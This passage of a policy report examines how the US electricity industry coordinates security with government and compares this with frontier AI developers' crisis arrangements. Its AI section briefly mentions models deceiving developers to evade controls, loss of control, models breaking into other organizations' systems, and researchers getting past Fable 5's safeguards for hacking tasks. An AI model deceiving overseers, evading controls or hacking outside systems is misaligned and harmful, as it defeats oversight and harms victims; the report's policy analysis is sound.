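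It is unclear how the council influenced the choice of equipment. Dragos sells monitoring technology. In the presentation *Collective Defense with Neighborhood Keeper*, two of its executives, Lee and Lavender (2021), said the company had heard that the council evaluated several vendors and that Dragos was chosen. The Department of Energy said the government would not select or endorse any product. Both accounts could be true if the industry made its own choice, but the council has apparently not published an evaluation. Some security managers worried that companies using sensors from a Dragos competitor would struggle to take part fully.

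Small utilities also had to find the money. According to Carrier Management (2021), an early draft of the plan proposed helping them pay, but the final version was vaguer about this. By August the department was promising financial support through the public power and cooperative associations.

### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

On February 23, 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm wrote to executives in electricity, oil and gas. She said she knew of no specific, credible threat to the United States but urged companies to prepare "to the highest possible level" (Department of Energy, 2022).

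She asked the executives to find out from their staff whether their companies had fully carried out the government's recommended protections and, if not, when they would. She also asked them to make sure that their security teams belonged to an information-sharing center and reported unusual activity sooner than they normally would. Finally, she asked them to review who would do what in an attack and to report any intrusion immediately.

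The letter shows why an official might want to reach a chief executive. A security team may have spent years asking for money to fix a known weakness, and a question from the boss can make the fix a higher priority. But Granholm wrote to executives directly, without mentioning the council. She described weeks of threat briefings and regular talks with the information-sharing centers. The council may have been active in private, but the letter is evidence for executive involvement in general and provides little evidence about the council.

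### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into American infrastructure and tries to stay there unnoticed. It often uses stolen passwords and a system's ordinary tools, so its activity looks like an employee's. US officials believe it wants to be able to disrupt services later, for instance during a war over Taiwan.

CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, according to Ball, who heads the E-ISAC. Microsoft and CISA did not warn the public until May 2023, so participants had a seven-month head start. This is strong evidence that the program can find serious threats, although the reporting began more than a year after the group became active in mid-2021.

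The council does not appear to have issued a public statement on Volt Typhoon, and its role seems to have been indirect. If its members' support helped CRISP reach most of the country's customers, the council deserves some credit for the early warning.

The same approach protected small utilities less well. Hackers tied to the Chinese government were inside the systems of a Massachusetts utility for nearly a year, according to *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Pallone, 2025). Attackers often break into smaller organizations first and use them to reach bigger targets, according to *Patrick Miller Testimony* (Miller, 2025). A program that covers 90 percent of customers can therefore still leave out many of the companies where an attack might start.

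### Why there has been no blackout

The lack of a known cyber-caused blackout is encouraging, but it is poor evidence that the council is effective, because mandatory standards may have done more to prevent one. NERC requires owners of the high-voltage grid to control access to their systems, install security updates, train employees and plan for recovery. These rules apply whether or not a company's chief executive takes part in the council, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

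The standards cannot be the full explanation either, because they mainly cover power plants and high-voltage lines and exclude much of the local network. According to *Testimony of Harry Krejsa* (Krejsa, 2025), only 10 to 20 percent of the electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight.

Attackers may also be holding back. A group that wants to cause a blackout during a war has good reason not to cause one now, because it would reveal its access and invite retaliation. In that case, the lights would stay on even if the defenses were poor. Attacks on control systems are also difficult and usually take months or years to prepare, according to *Testimony of Mr. Zachary Tudor* (Tudor, 2025). Few serious attempts are publicly known, so luck could explain part of the record.

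A more useful measure would be how long intruders spend inside a network before anyone notices. By that standard, CRISP's early report on Volt Typhoon is a good sign and the Massachusetts case is a bad one.

### What witnesses told Congress

Five witnesses discussed grid security at the House hearing on December 2, 2025. The industry witnesses broadly agreed that sharing information works and that Congress should pay for more of it. Several of them ran, used or received money from the programs they praised.

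Krejsa, who had worked on cyber policy in the Pentagon and the White House, was more critical. He said the bodies protecting infrastructure had been slow to bring in newer energy businesses, such as those that run batteries or coordinate thousands of small power sources through software. These companies are often small and have little security experience. The council's 2023 charter gives the clean power association a seat, but that may do little to reach them.

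Tudor, of Idaho National Laboratory, said the country had become more resilient but had "not kept pace" with the threat. He wanted a task force to coordinate agencies' response to Chinese hacking, which suggests the confusion security managers described in 2021 remained.

The main problem for cooperatives was money. The Department of Energy had announced $80 million in cybersecurity awards to support more than 400 of them, but most of it had not arrived, according to *Testimony of Tim Lindahl* (Lindahl, 2025). The cooperatives' association helps run the council, but that had evidently not been enough to get the money released.

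Democrats on the committee blamed the Trump administration for weakening the agencies that utilities rely on. Pallone said the Department of Energy had lost more than 3,500 employees that year. Representative Robert Menendez said the administration had fired more than 1,000 people at CISA and moved others to unrelated work such as immigration enforcement, Utility Dive reported.

These figures cover whole agencies, and neither man said how many of the lost employees had worked with utilities, so the effect on the council is uncertain. Its members can presumably still reach the Energy Secretary, but the Secretary needs analysts to investigate a warning and staff to release a grant. Cuts to these employees would weaken the council even if every executive kept attending.

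At another hearing the following month, Aaronson said existing law did not adequately protect utilities that left an attacker in their networks at an agency's request. An agency might ask for this so that investigators can watch the attacker. It would help if executives and senior officials settled the legal question before an attack, but that would probably take an act of Congress.

### AI that finds software flaws

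By 2026, AI models could find software flaws quickly and in large numbers. This is a particular problem for utilities, because their control systems often stay in service for 30 or 40 years and engineers cannot safely update them whenever a supplier releases a fix. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this does little for a utility that cannot repair them.

In a joint letter in May 2026, a group of trade associations asked the federal government to coordinate a response to AI cyber risks, according to Salivio (2026) in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*. They called for voluntary practices for developing, testing and releasing advanced AI, and wanted AI developers, government and infrastructure operators to test models together and share what they found. They also asked for simpler rules on reporting attacks and a stronger public system for cataloging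 software flaws, which would have to handle many more reports.

The signatories Salivio names include associations for banks, health care, software and electrical equipment makers. They do not include the council or any of the three main utility associations. Utilities would benefit from much of what the letter requested, but the letter was not their joint position.

The council does not appear to have announced any action of its own on AI-enabled hacking. In its April 2026 brochure, it mentions "novel and unknown challenges" from artificial intelligence and promises to use the industry's full strength against future threats. The projects it describes include work on wildfires, supply shortages and emergency communications, but none specifically on flaws that AI has found. Members may have discussed the subject privately with officials.

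The council could usefully press equipment suppliers for faster security fixes. The security managers in the 2021 fellowship said that a single customer often cannot make a supplier improve its security, even by refusing to buy. The council's members run many of the country's largest utilities and could make the request together, although they would need legal advice on how far competing buyers can coordinate.

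## What happened when the council lost its legal protection in 2025?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council kept working after the Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, but for almost sixteen months it lacked the exemption that had let it advise the government in private. Storm calls and threat analysis seem to have continued, while executives' and officials' planning between emergencies probably suffered most. ANCHOR-CI, which replaced CIPAC in July 2026, restores the exemption but also lets a federal official decide who sits on councils like this one.

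### Why the meetings needed an exemption

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers groups that give federal agencies collective advice. They generally have to meet in public, publish their papers and give 15 days' notice, according to a summary by the Department of Homeland Security. They also need a balanced membership, which would be difficult for a council of utility executives and trade-association heads. An individual chief executive can still phone the Energy Secretary, but the legal problem arises when a standing group of executives meets officials and makes joint recommendations, which is a large part of a coordinating council's job.

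When the Department of Homeland Security (2006) created CIPAC, it cited a warning that attackers could use information from meetings like CIPAC's to cause failures across several kinds of infrastructure. It therefore exempted CIPAC from FACA under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. That section gives the power to grant exemptions to the Secretary of Homeland Security, so the Department of Energy, the council's main partner, could not use it to restore the exemption.

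Later secretaries kept the exemption. CIPAC's charter was last renewed on September 9, 2024, for two years, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Six months later, Secretary Kristi Noem shut CIPAC down.

### A search for another legal basis

A department spokesperson said the closure would "eliminate redundancies" and reduce waste, according to Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust*. The industry appears to have had little warning. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute was testifying to Congress on March 11 when he departed from his script to respond to "the news this morning" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He said it was not the industry's place to decide how the government organizes itself, but that CIPAC gave these partnerships "extraordinary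 protections."

Some people in the field were glad to see CIPAC end. One of them was Larry Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance. He told Axios that the framework had been badly designed from the start and that the existing approach was "not working at all."

On March 21, fifteen energy trade associations wrote to Noem and Energy Secretary Chris Wright. The three associations that run the electricity council signed, along with groups for oil, gas, pipelines and propane. The signers accepted the administration's wish for fewer advisory committees and did not insist on getting CIPAC back. They asked for some arrangement that would preserve the exemption, because hostile governments could use open meetings to pick targets.

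Three weeks later, Adrienne Lotto, who runs grid security at the American Public Power Association, wrote to Department of Energy officials about the council's meetings. Chief executives and officials had a joint meeting tentatively scheduled for June 27, and they needed a lawful way to hold it in private. Lotto (2025), in *ESCC Industry Government Collaboration*, offered three options:

1. **Reinstate CIPAC.** Lotto called this the most efficient solution.
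2. **Issue a new executive order.** The President could tell the Department of Energy to work with the industry through the council, and state that FACA did not apply.
3. **Rely on an existing executive order.** FACA lets the President or an agency head close part of a meeting that would probably reveal properly classified information. Lotto suggested using the order that created the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body on energy policy.

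The first option was the simplest, but it depended on the department that had just abolished CIPAC. The second was legally uncertain because FACA is an act of Congress, and a President may not be able to set it aside by order.

The third option looks weakest. The passage Lotto quoted from the order is about cooperation between the government and energy companies, and does not classify anything. Even with a better order, it would have covered only classified discussions. Much of what utilities want to keep private, such as which substations are hardest to replace, may not be classified.

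Lotto also asked to meet the department's political appointees before anyone finalized the June plans, saying this would avoid "missteps" in dealing with career staff. The request may have been ordinary caution a few months into a new administration, when career officials could not be sure what their new bosses wanted. It also meant the industry would settle the direction of the talks with the appointees first.

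### The meeting planned for June 27

The agenda, *Joint Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) & Energy Government Coordinating Council (EGCC)* (2025), sets out a day at the Department of Energy's headquarters. It begins with ninety minutes of briefing and discussion at the secret level and an hour at the top-secret level. After the participants collect a box lunch, an unclassified session runs from 12:15 to 3:00 p.m. The main topics are:

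- "Energy Dominance and Resource Adequacy" (50 minutes)
- "Emergency Preparedness and Response — All Hazards" (45 minutes)
- "Grid Security and National Defense" (45 minutes)

No public record appears to confirm that the meeting took place, and the agenda gives no legal basis for keeping it private. If it went ahead as planned, officials could have closed the morning session to the public because the material was classified. They would have needed another justification for the afternoon, perhaps that officials were exchanging information rather than asking for advice.

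### How much the council lost

Adrienne Lotto told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that the lack of any replacement for CIPAC "hinders the ability of industry to engage fully" with the government (*Testimony of Adrienne Lotto*, 2026). She gave no example of a meeting the council had canceled or a subject it had dropped. At the same hearing, Aaronson urged the government to release the replacement.

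The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until it had legal protection again, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Smart Cities Dive reported that representatives of several other industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials. The electricity council may have done the same, but nobody has said so publicly.

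Much of the electricity industry's work with the government continued. The Energy Threat Analysis Center was still issuing memos on Salt Typhoon in August 2025, the GridEx executive tabletop took place that November, and the council met repeatedly during Winter Storm Fern the following January. Analysts who study an intrusion and executives who ask for a road waiver are mostly not giving group advice, so FACA is less of an obstacle for them. But Aaronson asked Congress to give the threat center legal tools for "candid discussion of extremely sensitive security and operational topics," so the industry was evidently dissatisfied with the protection there too.

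Losing the protection probably posed the greatest risk to slower discussions, such as how to restart the grid after an attack or which weaknesses to fix first. The effects of a lost year of planning might not appear until the next serious attack, and even then they would be hard to separate from those of other causes.

### ANCHOR-CI

By January 2026, Homeland Security had told the industry that a replacement was ready to publish. Smart Cities Dive reported that turmoil in the department's leadership then delayed it. Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem as secretary, was sympathetic to companies that felt the department had abandoned them, according to a source cited in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. On July 1, the department published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical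 Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI.

The notice exempts the new framework from FACA, so its councils can again advise the government in private. The framework allows regional councils, industry councils and councils for problems common to several sectors, as well as councils for single sectors. It lasts two years, and the secretary can renew it.

Reports differ on whether ANCHOR-CI restored all the protections companies had under CIPAC. FDD's brief says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reported that it leaves out liability protections that had made companies more comfortable sharing information. Errol Weiss, security chief at the health industry's information-sharing center, told the outlet that the government still had to address companies' "legal exposures." Section 871 lets the secretary exempt a committee from the open-meeting law, but that exemption does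 not shield companies from lawsuits or regulators. Any liability protection under CIPAC must therefore have had another basis, which the reports do not identify.

The bigger change for the electricity council would be in who chooses its members. Under its own charter, the trade associations do. Under ANCHOR-CI, the director of CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, can approve or remove any member, according to CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA official. CISA can also appoint members of its own, while the Department of Energy can only recommend people.

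There is a reasonable case for giving the CISA director a say in who sits on the council. A former official wrote that membership of the old councils could be stagnant and that newcomers faced barriers. The electricity council has some of the same features. Several of its members are long-serving, and it reserves no seats for grid operators. A CISA director could put a grid operator back on the council without waiting for the utility associations to agree.

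The same power could make the council less useful. An executive who knows that a federal official can remove members may be slower to tell the government that its response is failing. Kelly Rae Murray, another former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that self-government had helped councils respond quickly and keep their members' confidence. Murray now runs an organization that promotes coordination across industries, so she has an interest in how CISA uses its new authority. She also wrote that the notice omits many details in CIPAC's charter, including rules on ethics, meetings, membership lists and records. CISA may put these in later bylaws.

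ANCHOR-CI's councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the official summary in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), but the electricity council has always worked mainly with the Department of Energy. If the two departments disagreed about who should represent the industry, the Energy Secretary might have to deal with a council that Homeland Security had chosen.

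It is unclear whether the electricity council has joined ANCHOR-CI. The council does not appear to have announced that it has, and CISA does not appear to have published a list of approved members. The council can keep meeting as a private body either way, but it would presumably have to accept CISA's terms to get the exemption.

CISA has meanwhile started to choose companies itself. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in November 2026 that it had picked about 100 infrastructure companies for talks on strengthening their systems. CISA compared a list of the companies most important to the country with five or six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value. It then approached the companies that appeared in both, and brought in the federal department responsible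 for each sector. Such direct talks can cover one company's systems in detail, but they are less suited to an emergency in which dozens of utilities need the same decision from Washington.

### The companies' own alliance

In February 2026, during the gap between the two frameworks, nine large companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Four were energy companies: Southern Company, Xcel Energy, Consolidated Edison and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. The others were JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T and Lumen. Most planning in these industries had covered a single sector, and the alliance wants to prepare for what it calls a "polycrisis," such as a natural disaster and a major cyber attack in the same region. Michele Guido, its executive director, told Utility Dive that companies had not planned for that combination.

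The alliance grew out of an older working group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives, so the end of CIPAC was not the only reason for it. But Utility Dive reported that the government's retreat gave the companies a new sense of urgency. Ben Flatgard, the alliance's chairman, said its purpose was to connect sectors that depend on each other to keep essential services running. The alliance's plan includes a study of those dependencies and a protocol for who makes which decisions in a national emergency.

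By late September the alliance had almost fifty member companies from six sectors, according to the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase now chairs it, and the technology members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bill Fehrman of American Electric Power, one of the electricity council's co-chairs, is also a member. In November the alliance advised chief executives to decide which of their assets matter most and to test their response and recovery plans (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

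A private alliance can hold closed meetings without a FACA exemption as long as it does not act as an advisory committee to the government. It could also become better than the electricity council at handling failures that spread between industries. But it cannot replace the federal government's role. Brian Harrell, a former CISA assistant director, told Utility Dive that such groups lack government intelligence and immunity from antitrust law. Flatgard agreed that the alliance needed the government's help.

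The alliance also represents a narrower part of the power industry. The energy members listed in September are investor-owned utilities and oil companies, with no municipal utility or cooperative. The alliance says it will share its work with operators of all sizes, and Flatgard said small utilities had a lot to teach large ones about handling a crisis. But receiving that work would not give public power and the cooperatives a seat on the alliance like the ones they have on the electricity council. The alliance also lacks the council's consulting role under section 215A, the law on grid security emergency orders.

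### Security talks or lobbying?

Private meetings can keep details about substation security from attackers, but they can also hide lobbying by companies. The council's charter calls it a "non-advocacy" body, yet the longest topic in the unclassified part of the June 2025 agenda was "Energy Dominance and Resource Adequacy." Energy dominance is the Trump administration's name for its energy policy. *Testimony of Alex Fitzsimmons* (2026) describes the Department of Energy's strategy under that name as stabilizing the existing energy system, making better use of it and then expanding it. Resource adequacy means having enough power plants and other supplies to meet demand.

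Decisions on those subjects can be worth billions of dollars to the companies attending. Since the start of 2025, for example, the department has repeatedly ordered old power plants to stay open. Customers, environmental groups and competing power producers also have an interest in such decisions, but they would not be at a private meeting between utilities and officials.

The people who arrange the council's meetings also do ordinary policy work. In her April 2025 email about the council, Lotto complained of "bureaucratic roadblocks" to measures that would protect the grid. She and her association's head of advocacy also attended a meeting where the association's chief executive presented public power's priorities to Wright, according to the American Public Power Association.

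The email and the agenda are public only because of a lawsuit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes many of the administration's energy policies, had asked the Department of Energy for messages between 30 political appointees and more than 80 outside organizations. It sued in June 2025 because the department had not responded, and the department later agreed to release documents every month. When the group announced the first batch, it highlighted requests from the oil and gas industry, including one for a tariff exemption, but did not accuse the electricity council of seeking favors.

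The industry can fairly answer part of this objection by noting that a shortage of power plants can cause blackouts just as an attack can. Electricity demand could grow by more than 100 gigawatts in five years, according to Fitzsimmons. Lotto also proposed in the email that the council "focus on issues related to security and emergency response," so the energy dominance item may have come from the administration.

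There is a strong case for keeping classified intelligence and details of the grid's weak points secret, especially while Chinese hackers are trying to stay inside utilities' networks, but a much weaker one for closing a general discussion of energy policy. The council and the department could hold that discussion in public, or at least publish the agenda and attendees' names. The June 2025 agenda is now public and seems to contain nothing an attacker could use.

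A FACA exemption does not protect records from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that the Sierra Club used. That gives outsiders some check on private meetings, but the process is slow, and a customer may learn about a policy discussion too late to object before the government decides.

### An exemption that one official can end

One Homeland Security secretary created the exemption in 2006, another ended it, and a third brought back a version of it. CIPAC's charter still had about eighteen months to run when Noem closed it, so the fixed term did not guarantee that the exemption would last. ANCHOR-CI depends on the same section of the law, so a secretary could end it early too, and it will expire in mid-2028 unless it is renewed.

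The council was more durable, because trade associations staff it and its members do not need federal permission to meet each other. Its relationships with officials also predate any one administration. But those relationships could not provide a legal exemption, and the Department of Energy could not restore CIPAC for its partners.

Congress could give the arrangement a firmer legal basis. CIPAC's supporters were already asking for this in March 2025, according to Axios. Section 215A names the electricity council but evidently does not exempt its regular meetings from FACA, since Lotto had to look for alternatives. A new law could exempt security discussions and require the council to publish agendas and attendance lists. Future secretaries would then need Congress's agreement to end the exemption.

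## What crisis arrangements do frontier AI developers already have?

The companies that build the most capable AI models can share security information with one another and let the US government test their models before release. Some laws also require them to report serious incidents. But they have no settled way to make decisions with the government in an emergency. Their chief executives meet senior officials fairly often, but they appear to have no equivalent of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, and none of the best-known proposals in Washington would clearly create one.

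OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among frontier AI developers, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also work on advanced models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

An emergency at a frontier AI developer would look different from a blackout. A model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would define four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a developer's loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

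### Sharing information

Developers share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to attack or misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. A company that discovers a way around its model's safeguards can warn the others, whose models may fail in the same way.

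The forum does part of the job that the E-ISAC does for utilities. It has far fewer members, but this matters less because very few companies train frontier models. However, the six did not include xAI or the Chinese developers. The agreement is between companies, so it does not by itself get a warning to the government. Like Cyber Mutual Assistance, the agreement is hard to judge from outside because the forum does not appear to publish how often members use it.

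The federal government has set up a separate exchange for information about software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding them that the company strictly limited its release. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), about twelve days late.

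Participants in the clearinghouse are supposed to avoid scanning the same software twice, check that each reported flaw is real, and agree on which ones to fix first. The White House announced in July that GOLD EAGLE was already taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, but it did not name any companies. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source models were involved, but he did not name them.

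GOLD EAGLE could be useful to utilities, which have to repair flaws that AI finds in their software. It would probably be much less useful to a developer that had lost control of its own model.

A third body, an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC), is still only a plan. The administration's AI Action Plan called for it in July 2025, and it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, later said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they had to set up "a separate, parallel group." He said this before ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC in July 2026, and the AI center does not appear to have opened since.

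### Testing models before release

Testing is the most developed of these arrangements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI looks mainly for national security risks, such as models helping users with hacking or biological weapons. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI cannot restrict a model, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

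The June order adds a second track that relies on the intelligence and cyber agencies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains the parts, which fit together like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
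3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to a group of trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together. They may include companies that run critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

Officials finished the framework around the beginning of August and planned to discuss it at the White House on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.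 Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has a procedure for responding when tests find something alarming.

### Reporting incidents

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires frontier developers to report accidents. California and the European Union require such reports, and New York will soon. The table compares their rules with the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal reporting duty.

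| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A new state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties apply since August 2025 | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
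| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is imminent danger to life |

A 15-day reporting deadline is far too long to help stop an accident, though it is reasonable for learning from one. California's emergency office is allowed but not required to pass reports on to the federal government, so it could be some time before federal officials read a serious report.

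The wording may also cause trouble. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. A power company knows when it has an outage, but a developer that catches its model hiding something may need weeks to decide whether this was dangerous deception or an ordinary error.

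Developers also disclose some incidents voluntarily, as several did in 2026 after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said these voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and wants compulsory reporting, power to investigate, and more information about the models companies use internally. Arnold also wants the government to define, before the next major incident, how it will respond, which a reporting law alone cannot do.

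### Deciding together in an emergency

Joint decision-making is the least developed of the four functions, and the best evidence is the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make the model carry out hacking-related tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. On June 12 the Commerce Department responded with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and a restricted model called Mythos 5.

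According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

The two sides were talking before the order. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. Anthropic argued that other released models could already do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. So the dispute was at least partly about facts, and a phone line to the right official would not have settled it. Other developers could have checked whether their own models behaved the same way, but there was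 apparently no established way to ask them that evening.

The electricity industry has clearer rules for such a confrontation, although nobody seems to have used them yet. A grid security emergency order has a legal trigger and an expiry date, and the government must consult the ESCC if there is time. The Commerce Department based its order on criteria that the public has never seen. In the agreement that ended the order, which was also private, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

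The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model. Congressional committees would get the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless there is new evidence. These limits resemble those on grid orders, but the article takes them from sanctions and foreign investment law. It does not propose a duty to consult an industry body.

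Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that the company did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default." In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that these episodes add up to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but any company considering a refusal would remember what had just happened to Anthropic.

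### Do the chief executives have a standing channel?

Frontier AI developers do not seem to have an equivalent of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. Their executives have plenty of contact with the government, but each meeting is a separate event. President Trump sat with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at the G7 summit in June. On September 29, he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with technology leaders at the White House, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026) reported that the expected guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

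Unlike an ESCC call, a lunch like this has no published membership, no secretariat to follow up, and no agreed plan for who calls whom. These differences would matter during a crisis. The guests at the September lunch were also not all from frontier developers. Palantir's chief executive, for example, was at the White House that day.

The utilities' chief executives turned similar ad hoc meetings into a committee within about six months. AI executives have had many more meetings without forming one, possibly because their talks have mostly been about what the rules should be. Utilities and officials could start from a task they both already accepted, restoring power.

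The developers can take a common position quickly when they want to. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday in September. But publicly supporting a policy is much easier than agreeing which company should switch off a model. Washington may also be losing goodwill toward the developers. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, some lawmakers and people in the White House saw the AI executives as a political liability.

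### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the President to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, which would bring AI companies into the partnership system that utilities already use. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* argues that so many services depend on a few models that a weakness in one could spread through all of them. Each company protects its own systems, but none can defend the whole industry against a foreign government.

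Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give it a lead federal agency, as electricity has in the Energy Department. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the industry and share what they could, and the companies would fall under the 2022 reporting law. Jessica Maksimov, one of the two authors, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

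The group defines the sector broadly, to include the developers, the data centers that run their models, the companies that design and make AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. This breadth makes sense for protecting a supply chain, but it would be less helpful for deciding what to do about a dangerous model, since most of those companies do not control one.

Other industries have asked for the same status and failed. The Biden administration considered space and biotechnology but left them out of its 2024 list. Officials said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already part of many other sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because no existing agency or set of rules matches its risks. That is probably true of stolen weights and deceptive models. But the group also stresses that AI is now used across government,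 finance, energy and defense, which is close to officials' reason for rejecting space.

Two former officials expect some kind of designation but doubt it would go smoothly. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at Homeland Security, believes frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads, and there are already some signs of this. The Commerce Department has an agreement to test Anthropic's models, while the Pentagon has labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Treasury runs the clearinghouse, and the NSA decides which models the June order covers. Hayden also noted that ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA call ad hoc meetings and add companies to existing sectors, so officials could get some of the benefits without a new designation.

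Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators to end up with the status. But he worries about the system they would join, telling CyberScoop that the existing sixteen sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." NIAC's 2015 comparison of six industries supports his view. Designation would normally lead to a sector coordinating council, but a government announcement would not be enough to make that council useful.

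### Bills and company plans

Most other proposals are about who may inspect a model and who may stop it.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require the access that the June order leaves voluntary. Developers would have to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in June 2026, which Khan compares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarize the essay and the reaction to it in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

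| Arrangement | Checks on a new model | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No |
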